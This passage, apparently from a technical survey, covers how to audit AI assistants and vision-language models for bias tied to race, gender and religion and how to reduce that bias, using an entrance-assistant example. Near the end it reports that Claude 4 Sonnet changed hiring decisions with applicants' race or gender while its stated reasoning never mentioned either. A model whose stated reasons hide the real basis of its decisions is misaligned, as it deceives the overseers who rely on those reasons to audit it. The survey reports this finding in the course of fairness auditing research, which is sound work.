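In the manager's test, $\sigma$ is 4 points, so two ratings differ by 4.5 points on average and six ratings span 10.1. The factor grows with the number of versions:

| Versions compared | Average spread, in noise standard deviations | Ratio to a two-run difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.82 |
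| 6 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.73 |

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If the assistant calls security at random on 10% of visits, two runs on one image disagree $2\times0.1\times0.9=18\%$ of the time. Six versions of the image, run once each, get mixed decisions $1-0.9^6-0.1^6\approx47\%$ of the time, 2.6 times as often. Comparing a counterfactual pair with two runs on one image avoids this error, because both comparisons involve two decisions.

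The correction is to compare the spread of scores across six versions with the spread across six runs. Morla and colleagues ran each version more than once and recorded how far each score fell from that version's average. They then drew six of these deviations at random, scaled them to the profile's noise, and measured their spread. They repeated this many times to estimate the spread that noise alone would produce. Before the correction, 32 of 40 sets of results had a spread larger than the noise. Afterwards, 10 did, and most of those came from a model so consistent that its noise was close to zero, which makes the ratio of spread to noise unreliable.

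Auditors need to repeat runs even when they can turn off the model's random sampling. With sampling off, Llama 3.1 8B returned the same score on 97.3% of repeated calls. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, whose sampling the researchers couldn't control, did so on 34.8%.

The size of the spread doesn't reveal whether the same group keeps coming last. For that, Morla and colleagues used a randomisation test. They shuffled the six group labels within each profile, recalculated each group's average score, and noted the gap between the highest and lowest averages. After $B=10{,}000$ shuffles, the p-value is

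$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one}}{1+B}.$$

Shuffling labels within a profile matters because some applicants are stronger than others. The test also has to use group averages, since shuffling labels within a profile can't change its highest or lowest score.

### Small effects in hiring

*AgentFairBench* contains 48 invented profiles with no pronoun, age or location. Each appears under six names that suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. A model decides whether to interview a job applicant, approve a loan or send an emergency patient for urgent evaluation, and gives a score. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from Llama 3.1 8B and three Anthropic models, Haiku, Sonnet and Fable. They also varied the instructions, for example by telling the model to decide directly, reason first or simulate a panel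 of two reviewers.

After a correction for multiple testing, 4 of the 34 combinations of model, task and instruction showed a consistent order among the groups. All four were in hiring, two with Sonnet and one each with Fable and Llama. The effects were small. The standard deviation between groups was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise, and the highest and lowest groups were 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on the 100-point scale.

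White men's names scored lowest in all four. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50.0% of applicants with White men's names and 64.6% with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that models favoured women and apparently Black applicants in written applications. But two Haiku results fell just short of significance, and in one of them Black men's names came last, with a larger gap of 4.5 points.

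Midway through the project, the researchers doubled the number of hiring profiles from 12 to 24, which provided a useful check on the direction of the result. White men's names came last in both the original 12 profiles and the new 12.

No result in lending or triage remained significant after the correction. With Haiku, the design would have detected a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations in one group's scores about nine times in ten, but a shift of 0.5 only about half the time. The result is therefore evidence against large effects, but smaller ones remain possible. Morla and colleagues recommend using 36 profiles with three runs each to detect the smaller shift reliably.

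The names also make the results harder to interpret, because a name can suggest social class as well as race. Two models that were given the names without profiles rated most of the Hispanic ones as belonging to people born abroad. Every decision came from a single model call, the "panel" was one model playing both reviewers, and no tool ever ran. *AgentFairBench* is a good guide to separating small effects from noise, but it contains no images or executed actions.

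### Paths from gender to a score

A disparity that clearly exceeds the noise may still have a legitimate explanation. If the men who apply for a job have more experience than the women, a screener that rewards experience will score men higher on average.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, separated such explanations with a method called path-specific effects. Let $x_0$ stand for female and $x_1$ for male, let $Y$ be the score, and let $W$ be everything on a résumé that gender may influence. The total effect has two parts:

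$$\underbrace{E[Y_{x_1}]-E[Y_{x_0}]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{E[Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}]-E[Y_{x_0}]}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{E[Y_{x_1}]-E[Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}]}_{\text{indirect}}.$$

The direct effect is the difference in score between a woman and a man with the résumé he would have had as a woman. The indirect effect is the change in the man's score when that résumé is replaced with the one he would have as a man.

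Yu and colleagues then split the indirect effect into a part that runs through job-relevant qualifications (education and years of experience) and a part that runs through proxies (name and home state). The split can depend on whether the qualifications or the proxies change first, so they averaged both orders. Under American employment law, an employer can defend a disparity that comes from job-related criteria if it shows that the criteria are necessary, but this defence does not cover a disparity that comes from names.

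Swapping names on a fixed profile can't measure effects that operate through qualifications, because the qualifications never change. Yu and colleagues therefore built 60,884 résumés from American population data, so that gender, education, experience and names are correlated roughly as they are among real workers. Four language models and four VLMs scored the résumés from 0 to 100 for five occupations. The table shows some of the gender effects in points, with positive numbers favouring men.

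| Model and occupation | Total | Direct | Job-relevant path | Proxy path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (text), accountants | 2.34 | 3.37 | 2.02 | −3.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini (text), software developers | −0.03 | −0.88 | 1.63 | −0.78 |
| InternVL2-8B (résumé image), construction labourers | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| InternVL2-8B (résumé image with photo), construction labourers | 7.16 | 7.36 | 0.19 | −0.39 |

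The total can mislead because effects on different paths can cancel out. When GPT-4o-mini scored software developers, men and women did equally well overall, but only because men's advantage from their qualifications offset their disadvantages on the other two paths. Direct and indirect effects cancelled out like this in 6 of the 120 tests for race and gender.

The direct effects are less reliable than they look. Yu and colleagues found them in 49 of the 80 tests without photographs and concluded that models infer gender or race from details such as names. But they define an effect that passes through a name as part of the proxy path. If gender shows on a résumé only through the name and qualifications, the true direct effect should be zero. The likely reason for the nonzero estimates is that the analysis sorted first names into broad types, such as "male-typical", so anything else the model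 picked up from a name could be counted as a direct effect. Some estimates are also very uncertain because names track gender so closely that there are few men with women's names to compare.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the division into paths is also a judgement. They treat home state as a proxy, but a hospital may have a good reason to care where a nurse holds a licence.

### What a photograph adds

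A photograph gives gender a real direct path to the model's decision, because it shows gender without relying on the name or qualifications. Yu and colleagues added artificial portraits in formal dress to the same résumés and repeated the test with the four VLMs. The direct effect of gender became noticeably larger in 8 of 20 comparisons.

The other 12 comparisons count against the claim that photographs always increase direct discrimination. Across all 20 published estimates, the direct effect grew in 12 and shrank in 8, about what chance might produce. Yu and colleagues also give no threshold for "noticeably" and report no test of the difference between the two conditions.

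The total effects are a better guide, since estimating them doesn't require sorting names into types. Adding the photographs moved them in men's favour in 15 of the 20 comparisons, but all except two of the changes were smaller than half a point. The larger exception was InternVL2-8B's 7-point preference for men as construction labourers, which an average over all the occupations would have obscured. The portraits may have differed in hairstyle or glasses, so gender may not fully explain even that effect.

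### What watching an agent cannot reveal

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that there are limits to what an auditor can learn from an agent's behaviour about whether it means to be fair. They consider an agent that acts as if it has a world model, a set of assumptions about what causes what. They assume that it chooses whatever it expects to work best and correctly predicts the effects of its own decisions.

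Let $Y$ be how good an outcome is by the agent's standards, from 0 to 1. For people in group $z_0$ in circumstances $c$, the counterfactual fairness gap of a decision $d$ is

$$\Upsilon=\hat E[Y_{d,z_1}\mid z_0,c]-\hat E[Y_d\mid z_0,c],$$

where $\hat E$ is an average according to the agent's world model. It measures how much the agent thinks the outcome would change if the same people had belonged to group $z_1$. If $m$ is the average outcome that an observer sees for these people, all the observer can conclude is that

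$$-m\le\Upsilon\le1-m.$$

If $m$ is 0.7, the gap is between −0.7 and 0.3. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1, however long the observer watches, because nobody sees the same person as a member of the other group. Behaviour alone therefore cannot establish that the agent's world model is unfair in this sense, or that it is close to fair.

Direct discrimination looks more promising. Here the gap, $\Psi$, is the difference in expected outcome when only the group changes and everything else stays fixed. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of all cases that involve each group in circumstances $c$, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the average outcomes in those cases. Then

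$$p_1m_1-p_0m_0-(1-p_0)\le\Psi\le p_1m_1-p_0m_0+(1-p_1).$$

Suppose two groups each make up half of the visitors, everyone comes in the same circumstances, and the average outcomes are 0.5 and 0.9. The gap is then between −0.3 and 0.7, which is narrower than the range of −1 to 1 that was possible before seeing the data. Bellot and colleagues present this narrower range as a contrast with counterfactual fairness. But the range always includes zero, so observation can't prove direct discrimination in the agent's world model either.

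These results apply to an observer who tries to infer an agent's assumptions only by watching it. They don't weaken a test in which the auditor edits the headscarf in an image and checks whether the assistant opens the door. Such a test can show that the assistant treats women who wear headscarves differently, but not that it *believes* they are less likely to have business in the building.

### Different cues for the same group

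Even in a well-controlled experiment, the result may depend on which cue the auditor picks. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four written cues to a user's race: a first name, African American dialect, earlier conversations and a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". It also compared all of these except dialect as cues to gender. The study used 14.8 million prompts to test Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 on medical, salary and legal questions whose answers shouldn't depend on race or gender.

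The choice of cue mattered more than the choice of group. Changes in a model's answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users when the cue was of the same kind, but at only 0.66 between different cues for the same group. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue put Black users ahead and another put them behind, and the same was true of gender. An audit with one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time, and about the direction of the gender gap 23% of the time. These percentages measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority isn't necessarily right.

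Some cues rarely lead a model to infer the user's race. When Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5.2 guess the user's race, it recognised Black users 99% of the time from a plain statement, 9% to 36% of the time from names, and less than 2% of the time from earlier conversations. GPT-5.2 also recommended salaries $1,239 higher for users it guessed were Black, while the cue itself made no significant difference.

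Cues also change more than the identity they signal. Dialect changes grammar and vocabulary, and earlier conversations change the topic. OLMo2 never identified a dialect speaker as Black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers, so the wording must have affected its answers in some other way. A headscarf could also affect a model's answers by hiding a visitor's hair. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, reporting each one separately, and checking what else each cue changes.

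### Why four audits disagreed

The format of the answer can also create or hide a bias. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) audited text-based "System One" decision models, which pick from a list of options and give each a probability without writing any text. Software then acts on the choice with no person in between. The best-known one, Jev, appeared in September 2026, and companies already use it to score job candidates.

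Four earlier audits of such models reached different conclusions. One changed the pronouns in its prompts and found that verdicts shifted by 1% to 18%. Another found no demographic effect in Jev. A third removed the "don't know" option, and confident stereotyped answers replaced it. The fourth found small gaps between groups in a pricing task, but the order of the options and irrelevant numbers also changed the answers.

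Mozo Quesada and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to these differences in method. This is an interpretation, because they didn't repeat the four audits under matched conditions, but their own 1,638,000 decisions from 12 models make it plausible. They used three checks, which are listed in their paper's title.

Swapping the order of the answer options changed between 0% and 73% of answers on the Bias Benchmark for QA, depending on the model and the topic. On another benchmark, the task was to judge whether the first of two sentences was the more stereotypical one. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, so it was almost always right when the more stereotypical sentence came first and almost always wrong when it came second. Averaging the two orders makes the model look neutral, even though its answers didn't depend on what the sentences said.

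Rerunning the same test with new random seeds changed only 0.52% of answers, so random variation can't explain the large effects of order.

"Read the mass" means looking at the probability of every option, not only at which one the model chose. Judged by its choices alone, Jev looks almost unbiased, because it chose "don't know" for 99.5% of the ambiguous questions. But when asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave "don't know" a probability of 0.64, the judge 0.36 and the cook 0.00. The same check would show whether a headscarf lowers the entrance assistant's probability of opening the door without changing its action. For the five other models built for this kind of answer, though, bias scores based on probabilities were no higher than those based on the chosen options.

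### An image-based audit, step by step

The manager could combine these methods to test whether a headscarf changes what the entrance assistant does.

1. Write the plan before testing. List the assistant's actions, rank them by harm, and decide which circumstances would justify a difference, such as a missing pass. Choose one main test. If the plan changes later, report the results under both versions.

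2. Film actors at the real entrance, in clear situations (a visitor holding up a pass) and ambiguous ones (a visitor waiting without ringing). Then run the assistant on the unedited images. If it always does the same thing in a scene, a small bias may not show there, so add scenes in which its actions vary.

3. Edit each image to add a headscarf. As controls, have the editor redraw the image without changing anything, and make another version with a woollen hat, which covers the hair without suggesting a religion. Add at least one other cue to religion, such as a pendant. People who don't know the purpose of the audit should check for accidental changes to skin, expression or lighting. Film some of the actors with and without a real scarf to check the editing itself.

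4. Make sure the audit could detect a bias. Replace the visitor with an empty doorway, and see whether the assistant's actions change. If they don't, it isn't using the picture. In separate sessions, ask it what the visitor is wearing, because the same question during a visit could influence the decision. Finally, instruct a copy of the assistant to question more women in headscarves, and confirm that the audit finds this planted bias.

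5. Vary the legitimate reasons separately from the scarf. Show each woman with and without a pass, and make two passes for her, one with a photograph in a headscarf and one without. If the extra identity checks disappear when the photograph matches what she is wearing, the assistant was probably having trouble comparing faces.

6. Run complete visits in a copy of the building's system, where tool calls operate a simulated door, calendar and security desk. Give both versions of a visitor the same calendar entries and spoken answers, and clear the assistant's memory between visits. Change the order in which the instructions list the tools. Record every request, question, refusal and delay, along with the probabilities of the actions if the model provides them.

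7. Run every image at least three times, mixing the versions in random order so that an update to the model can't affect only one group. Record the exact model version and date.

8. Average the repeated runs within each scene, then shuffle the "scarf" and "no scarf" labels within scenes to test for a consistent difference. Compare any spread across several versions with noise from the same number of runs, and correct for the number of tests. Report every cue, action and type of scene separately.

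9. Repeat the main test with new actors and scenes, having fixed the expected direction in advance.

The number of scenes depends on the smallest disparity the manager wants to detect. Let $q$ be the share of pairs that flip, including random flips, and $\delta$ the disparity. With one run per version, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level takes about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

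pairs. If 8% of pairs flip and the disparity is 4 percentage points, $n$ is about 390. For a disparity of 2 points it is about 1,570. The pairs should come from different scenes, since running one scene 390 times would show only how the assistant behaves in that scene.

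## Can models be changed so that they do not act on inferred identity?

Suppose the audit finds that the entrance assistant calls security more often when a visitor wears a headscarf. The manager could hide the headscarf from the model, change the instructions, retrain the model, edit its activations, change how it chooses words, or check each action before the software carries it out. Several of these methods greatly reduce measured bias, but researchers have tested them mostly on race and gender, and on models' answers rather than their actions.

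### Hiding the cue

The simplest remedy is to change the model's input instead of the model. In the résumé test by Yu and colleagues, leaving out the photographs would have removed InternVL2-8B's 7-point preference for men as construction labourers. Hiding part of an image may reduce ability only slightly. The robots in *HABIT*, for example, did about as well after training with blurred faces.

But partial masking leaves other cues in place. Karvonen and Marks (2025) show this with text in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, where they anonymised résumés and then added one line linking the applicant to a college. Open models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black Howard University and Morehouse College over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college also suggests prestige and region, but an edit to the models' internals that targeted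 only race removed much of the preference. Masking more of an image can remove information the model needs. Blurring a visitor's whole body at the entrance would hide her headscarf, but it could also hide a wheelchair.

### Telling the model to ignore identity

Karvonen and Marks also tested four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed fairness framework. The models read résumés that differed only in cues to race or gender and decided whether to interview each applicant.

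With little other context, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2 percentage points in all four open models tested. The researchers then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

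The bias was about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases do not seem to explain it. Having the commercial models reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An instruction that works in a simple test may therefore fail once the assistant also has a calendar, a description of the building and a list of security rules.

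Fairness instructions are unreliable with images too. In *GGSS*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a fairness instruction to questions about people in photographs. The racial gap in salary answers fell by 66% in one version of LLaVA-1.6 and rose by 85% in another.

More elaborate prompts can also make a model less accurate. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that makes a VLM explain possible biases before it answers. On questions about people's occupations, the prompt cut LLaVA-1.5's gender bias score from 23.2 to 13.6, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 62.1%. On MMBench, a general test of VLMs, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 48.8%.

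### Training on counterfactual pairs

Training can reward a model for treating two versions of a person alike. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) does this for text models with reinforcement learning. The paper finds that standard reinforcement learning for instruction following perpetuates bias. It adjusts the rewards so that the prompts for both versions have the same expected reward.

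The training set contains about 2,500 pairs, each labelled by whether demographic information affects what a correct answer must contain. The researchers equalise rewards only for pairs where it doesn't. Without these labels, training could teach a model that US military conscription treats men and women alike. On several forced-choice benchmarks, the method made answers more consistent within pairs while preserving their quality.

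Pairs of edited photographs could serve the same purpose for a VLM. Training on such pairs would target how the model treats people, while the training behind Safe-LLaVA targets what the model mentions. But it requires access to the model's weights, and its benefits may not extend to cues or situations missing from the pairs.

Some training methods also reduce a model's ability more than others. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* cites earlier research on gender bias in VLMs in which training a small set of added weights gave the best balance between fairness and ability. Pruning, which deletes weights linked to bias, reduced ability much more.

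### Moving everyone to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks had more success with editing activations than with instructions. For each layer, they averaged a model's activations over texts about two groups, such as Black and White people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction $u$ of length 1. Let $b$ be the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. For every activation $h$, the edit is

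$$h'=h-(h\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

If the groups' average values along the direction are 2 and 6, the edit sets everyone's value to 4. Setting every value to 0 would also erase the difference, but 0 may be far from the model's normal range. That simpler edit left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The midpoint edit reduced the gap in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them, including the realistic settings where instructions had failed. It worked on résumés even though the researchers had found the directions using invented scenarios.

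The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, it changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders. Applying the edit requires access to the model's activations.

### How many directions hold a trait?

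A single direction may not capture everything a model encodes about race. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in CLIP, which represents each image as a list of 512 numbers. An existing method, SFID, finds the 100 numbers most useful for predicting a trait and replaces them with neutral averages. After this treatment, a linear probe could still identify race in 70.9% of FairFace pictures, compared with 71.4% before treatment and 14.3% by guessing.

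Zhao and colleagues used directions that mix many numbers at once. They trained a linear classifier to predict the trait, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated. If the rows of $U$ are the removed directions and $\bar x$ is a neutral average, an image vector $x$ becomes

$$x'=x-U^\top Ux+U^\top U\bar x.$$

Everyone then has the same values along those directions. The table shows how accurately a probe could still read each trait after the directions for race were removed.

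| Directions removed | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| 1 | 71.5% | 94.7% | 60.3% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 94.7% | 59.9% |
| 10 | 19.1% | 68.3% | 47.5% |

Removing one direction had no measurable effect, so the model encodes race redundantly. Removing ten made race almost unreadable but also removed much of the information about gender and age. Removing five was a better compromise. Other information about the image could be lost in the same way. If the directions that encode religion overlap with those for clothing, removing religion thoroughly could make the entrance assistant worse at recognising a uniform.

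### Does less readable identity mean fairer results?

Removing five directions made race, gender and age much harder to read than SFID did, but the results were not clearly fairer. Zhao and colleagues had CLIP sort photographs into 52 occupations and measured the gap between two demographic groups. In one version of CLIP, the gap was 11.60 before any changes, 10.15 after SFID, and 9.94 after removing five directions. For the two other encoders, the methods differed by less than 0.1. Each estimate had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the differences between the methods are too small to show that either is fairer.

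The way CLIP chooses a label helps explain this. It compares the image vector $x$ with a text vector $t_c$ for each occupation $c$. Removing a direction $u$ from the image lowers the score $x\cdot t_c$ by

$$(x\cdot u)(u\cdot t_c).$$

If the occupation vectors have almost no component along $u$, the second factor is near zero, and removing $u$ hardly affects the label, even if $u$ clearly reveals race. A direction too weak for a probe to detect can also have a large effect on one label. The manager would therefore still have to test the assistant's behavior.

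### Rotating the image tokens

Sun and colleagues tested GGSS, a method for VLMs that write answers. It edits image tokens between the connector and the language model without changing the model's weights.

To find the directions associated with race, the researchers used Chen and colleagues' face-edited photographs. They averaged the image tokens of each picture and scaled the result to length 1. Within each set of pictures that differed only in race, they measured how far each version lay from the set's centre. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard method, to find the four directions that explained most of these differences.

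Simply subtracting those directions would shorten the tokens. For example, a vector of length 5 with an identity component of 3 would have length 4 afterwards. GGSS rotates the token instead, towards a target with the identity component removed, and keeps its original length. How far it rotates depends on an overall strength $\alpha$ and a gate

$$g=0.3+0.7\times\text{sigmoid}(5z),$$

where $z$ measures how strong the token's identity component is compared with a typical training picture. A token with a typical component has $z=0$ and $g=0.65$, so at $\alpha=1$ it rotates 65% of the way. The gate should mostly spare tokens for the background, but in Qwen3-VL-4B, 72% of tokens had a gate above 0.9. GGSS was therefore less selective than its design suggests.

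The tests covered racial gaps in answers about salary and education, forced choices about income, and gender gaps in telling nurses from doctors. The average bias score fell by 55% in Pixtral-12B, 60% in Qwen3-VL-4B, and 80% and 90% in two versions of LLaVA-1.6. Accuracy on MMStar, a benchmark of general ability, stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original. The reductions in bias are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of the change using the same tests. When they chose it using some of the people and tested it on others, bias fell by 27% to 34% in Pixtral and 34% to 41% in Qwen.

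They also tried a small salary test, which is closer to a decision. The gender gap in recommended CEO salaries fell from 88,000 to 55,000 with Qwen and from 144,000 to 33,000 with Pixtral. The test used only ten biographies, so the estimates are very uncertain, and the researchers treat them as supporting evidence at most.

### Switching off features for a group

*Interpretable Debiasing* applies a sparse autoencoder to an encoder's output, representing each picture with only a few active features. The researchers trained the autoencoder on faces without demographic labels. They then used labels to find features that were active for at least 90% of one group but less than 90% of every other group. They set the strongest of these for each group to zero and rebuilt the output. For the final vector, they usually mixed 60% of the rebuilt version with 40% of the original.

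With InternVL2-8B, the share of prompts on which the model answered "yes" significantly more often for one gender fell by 40% to 50%, while general performance scores fell by 4 to 10 points. Using only the rebuilt vector reduced bias further but hurt performance much more. CLIP's accuracy on an easy object-recognition test was 99.5% originally, 97.5% with the 60% mixture and 59.1% with the rebuilt vector alone.

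In an image-search test with CLIP, the gender imbalance score was 13.9 after the researchers switched off "gender" features and 14.1 after they switched off random ones as a control. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from passing the image through the autoencoder, which may have discarded other details. Switching off the race or age features reduced imbalance more than switching off random ones. For race, the scores were 55.8 and 61.0, respectively.

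### Blending two versions of the same person

Xiao and colleagues leave the original picture's representation in place and add a second one. Their method, counterfactual ensemble decoding, changes how a VLM chooses each word. It works as follows:

1. Train linear classifiers on about 1,000 pictures per group to find a direction for gender or race at each layer of the image encoder.
2. Move a new picture's representation along that direction, so that a representation of a woman becomes more like that of a man, for example. No one edits the picture itself.
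3. Run the language model on both representations and find the layer where their predictions for the next word differ most.
4. Blend the predictions at that layer, giving more weight to those with lower uncertainty, and choose the next word from the result. Exclude any word whose original probability is less than a tenth of the top word's.

If $\ell$ is the vector of word scores from the original representation and $\hat\ell$ the one from the altered version, the blend is

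$$\ell_{\text{blend}}=w\,\ell+\hat w\,\hat\ell,$$

with a separate weight for each word. With perfect counterfactuals and equal weights, a man and a woman in otherwise identical pictures would get the same blend, because each would contribute one male and one female version. The altered representations are not perfect, so some bias remains.

On the occupation questions, the gender bias score fell from 23.2 to 7.9 in LLaVA-1.5, from 15.7 to 4.1 in Qwen3-VL and from 16.2 to 9.1 in InternVL2. Accuracy rose slightly in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 and fell by 1.7 percentage points in Qwen3-VL. In open descriptions, the difference in stereotyped words between men and women fell by 38% on average. Generating 128 tokens with LLaVA-1.5 took 7.8 seconds instead of 5.5.

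These averages can hide changes in individual cases. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer was "legal secretary". Before blending, the model gave that answer a probability of 94% for one picture and 77% for its gender-swapped copy. After blending, the probabilities were 76% and 82%. The gap shrank and reversed, but the probability of the correct answer for the first picture also fell by 18 percentage points.

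In the second, LLaVA-1.5 had to match a face to the word "terrorist". Before blending, it chose Black people 39% of the time and White people 12%. After blending, it chose each of four racial groups between 21% and 29% of the time. This looks fairer by the benchmark's measure, but the model still matches people to "terrorist" because of their faces.

### When a model guesses who the user is

Similar edits can reduce guesses about a user's identity. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied conversations that ended with a request for five films. Users never stated their race, gender or age, but some mentioned things associated with a group, such as celebrating Kwanzaa. All the cues were text, and the models had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

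Cues associated with Black people and with children changed the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with White people changed them in none, perhaps because the models' default recommendations already suited the stereotype. The researchers measured how much the activations in each conversation differed from those in a matched conversation without the cues. Larger differences often accompanied larger changes in the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. But the differences may reflect the topics mentioned rather than an inference about who the user is.

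The researchers then averaged the differences into a direction $v$ of length 1 for each trait and altered the activations in three of the models:

$$h'=h-\alpha(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

At $\alpha=1$, the edit removes the component along $v$. The strongest edits used $\alpha=5$, which leaves a component four times as large as the original in the opposite direction. At that strength the edit reverses the cue instead of hiding it, which is like telling a model that a user is not a child instead of not mentioning the user's age.

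At $\alpha=5$, the edits reduced the share of films associated with a racial group by 9 to 13 percentage points in Qwen3-8B. On a broader measure of change in recommendations, the edits had up to 9.2 times the effect of an instruction to ignore demographics. In Mistral-7B, that instruction moved recommendations towards the stereotype in three of six comparisons. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points at $\alpha=5$ and 0.6 at $\alpha=1$.

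The edits did not reliably remove one trait while leaving another unaffected. When conversations contained cues to two traits, removing one significantly reduced recommendations of films associated with it in only 7 of 18 settings, and the other trait was unaffected in only 3 of those 7. Yan and colleagues also warn that removing age could stop a model from recommending suitable films to a child. Users might prefer to see and correct the model's guess about their identity, but none of these edits lets them do so.

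### What a model loses with the trait

The main objection to removing a trait is that models sometimes need it, for instance to describe a visitor to the blind receptionist or to offer a step-free route. A model that can't recognise a headscarf can't use a month of camera images to tell the manager whether guards stop women in headscarves more often.

Sun and colleagues tested part of this objection by asking Qwen3-VL-4B to name people's race and gender at different steering strengths. A racial gap of zero would mean the model gave the same distribution of salary and education answers for every racial group.

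| Strength | Recognises race | Racial gap in answers | Recognises gender | Gender gap, nurse or doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 14.65 | 97.5% | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 76.2% | 6.54 | 96.3% | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | 20.0% | 5.10 | 42.5% | 0.175 |

At the strength used for Qwen's main results, the model recognised race no better than chance among five groups, so the objection is correct about the strongest edits. But at a lower strength of 0.5, the racial gap fell by 55% and the model could still recognise race almost as well as before. The gender gap barely fell until recognition had also worsened.

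The model could no longer identify race, but the benchmarks of general ability did not reveal this loss because few of their questions depend on a person's race or gender. Its accuracy on MMStar, for example, hardly changed. Steering one trait can also affect another. Steering race in one version of LLaVA-1.6 lowered its accuracy on gender from 93.8% to 81.2%.

Removing a trait has an advantage over trying to block its influence because nobody has to predict every situation where it might matter. The edit by Karvonen and Marks worked in hiring contexts where instructions did not. But blocking can be limited to specific actions, which suits an assistant that should ignore a headscarf when deciding about security yet mention it to the receptionist.

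Training on pairs aims to teach models to use a trait only when it matters, by labelling those cases. Counterfactual ensemble decoding also leaves the original representation readable, but it blends every answer in the same way, whether or not the trait matters. If someone asks whether a visitor is a man or a woman, one counterfactual version favours "man" and the other "woman", so blending could make a correct answer less certain. Xiao and colleagues don't test this directly.

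Software could instead switch the edit on and off. GGSS can't adapt to the question by itself because it acts on image tokens before they reach the language model, but the developer could choose a strength for each request. The entrance assistant could use an edited representation to make security decisions and an unedited one to offer a route. This would take two runs of the model, and the unedited run would need to have no control over security.

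| Method | Cues | Traits | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint edit | Text | Race, gender | Interview decisions |
| Pair training | Text | Demographic details | Forced choices and answer quality |
| Subspace removal | Images | Race, gender, age | Readability, labels and search results |
| Sparse autoencoder | Images | Race, gender, age | Search results and answers to questions |
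| GGSS | Images | Race, gender | Labels, choices and a small salary test |
| Ensemble decoding | Images | Race, gender | Multiple-choice answers and descriptions |
| Removing implicit cues | Text | Race, gender, age | Film recommendations |

Only Karvonen and Marks mainly tested decisions about people, and they used text. None of these studies measured executed tool calls or a robot's movements, and none removed information about religion, disability or sexual orientation from a VLM's representation.

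### Checking actions before they happen

The manager could also leave the model unchanged and limit what the software lets it do. There seems to be little published evidence on how well this works for identity bias, but some drawbacks are predictable.

Reading the model's reasons would not be a sufficient check. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either trait.

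Running a counterfactual pair on each visit would be more informative. The software could edit the scarf out of the camera image, run the assistant on both versions, and refer the visitor to a receptionist if the actions differed. In the earlier example, 8% of pairs produced different actions, so about 80 visits in 1,000 would go to the receptionist. But identical images produced different actions 6% of the time, so random variation alone would cause about 60 referrals. The check would roughly double the model's running costs, and the editing would delay every visitor.

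A fixed rule would be easier to implement. The software could block calls to security unless the log contained evidence from a short list, such as a forced door or an explicit threat. The assistant could still recognise a headscarf and describe it to the receptionist, but the scarf alone could not trigger a call. The rule's reliability would depend on the source of the evidence, though. A door sensor can confirm that someone forced the door, whereas "threatening behaviour" would be another judgement by the same model from the same picture.
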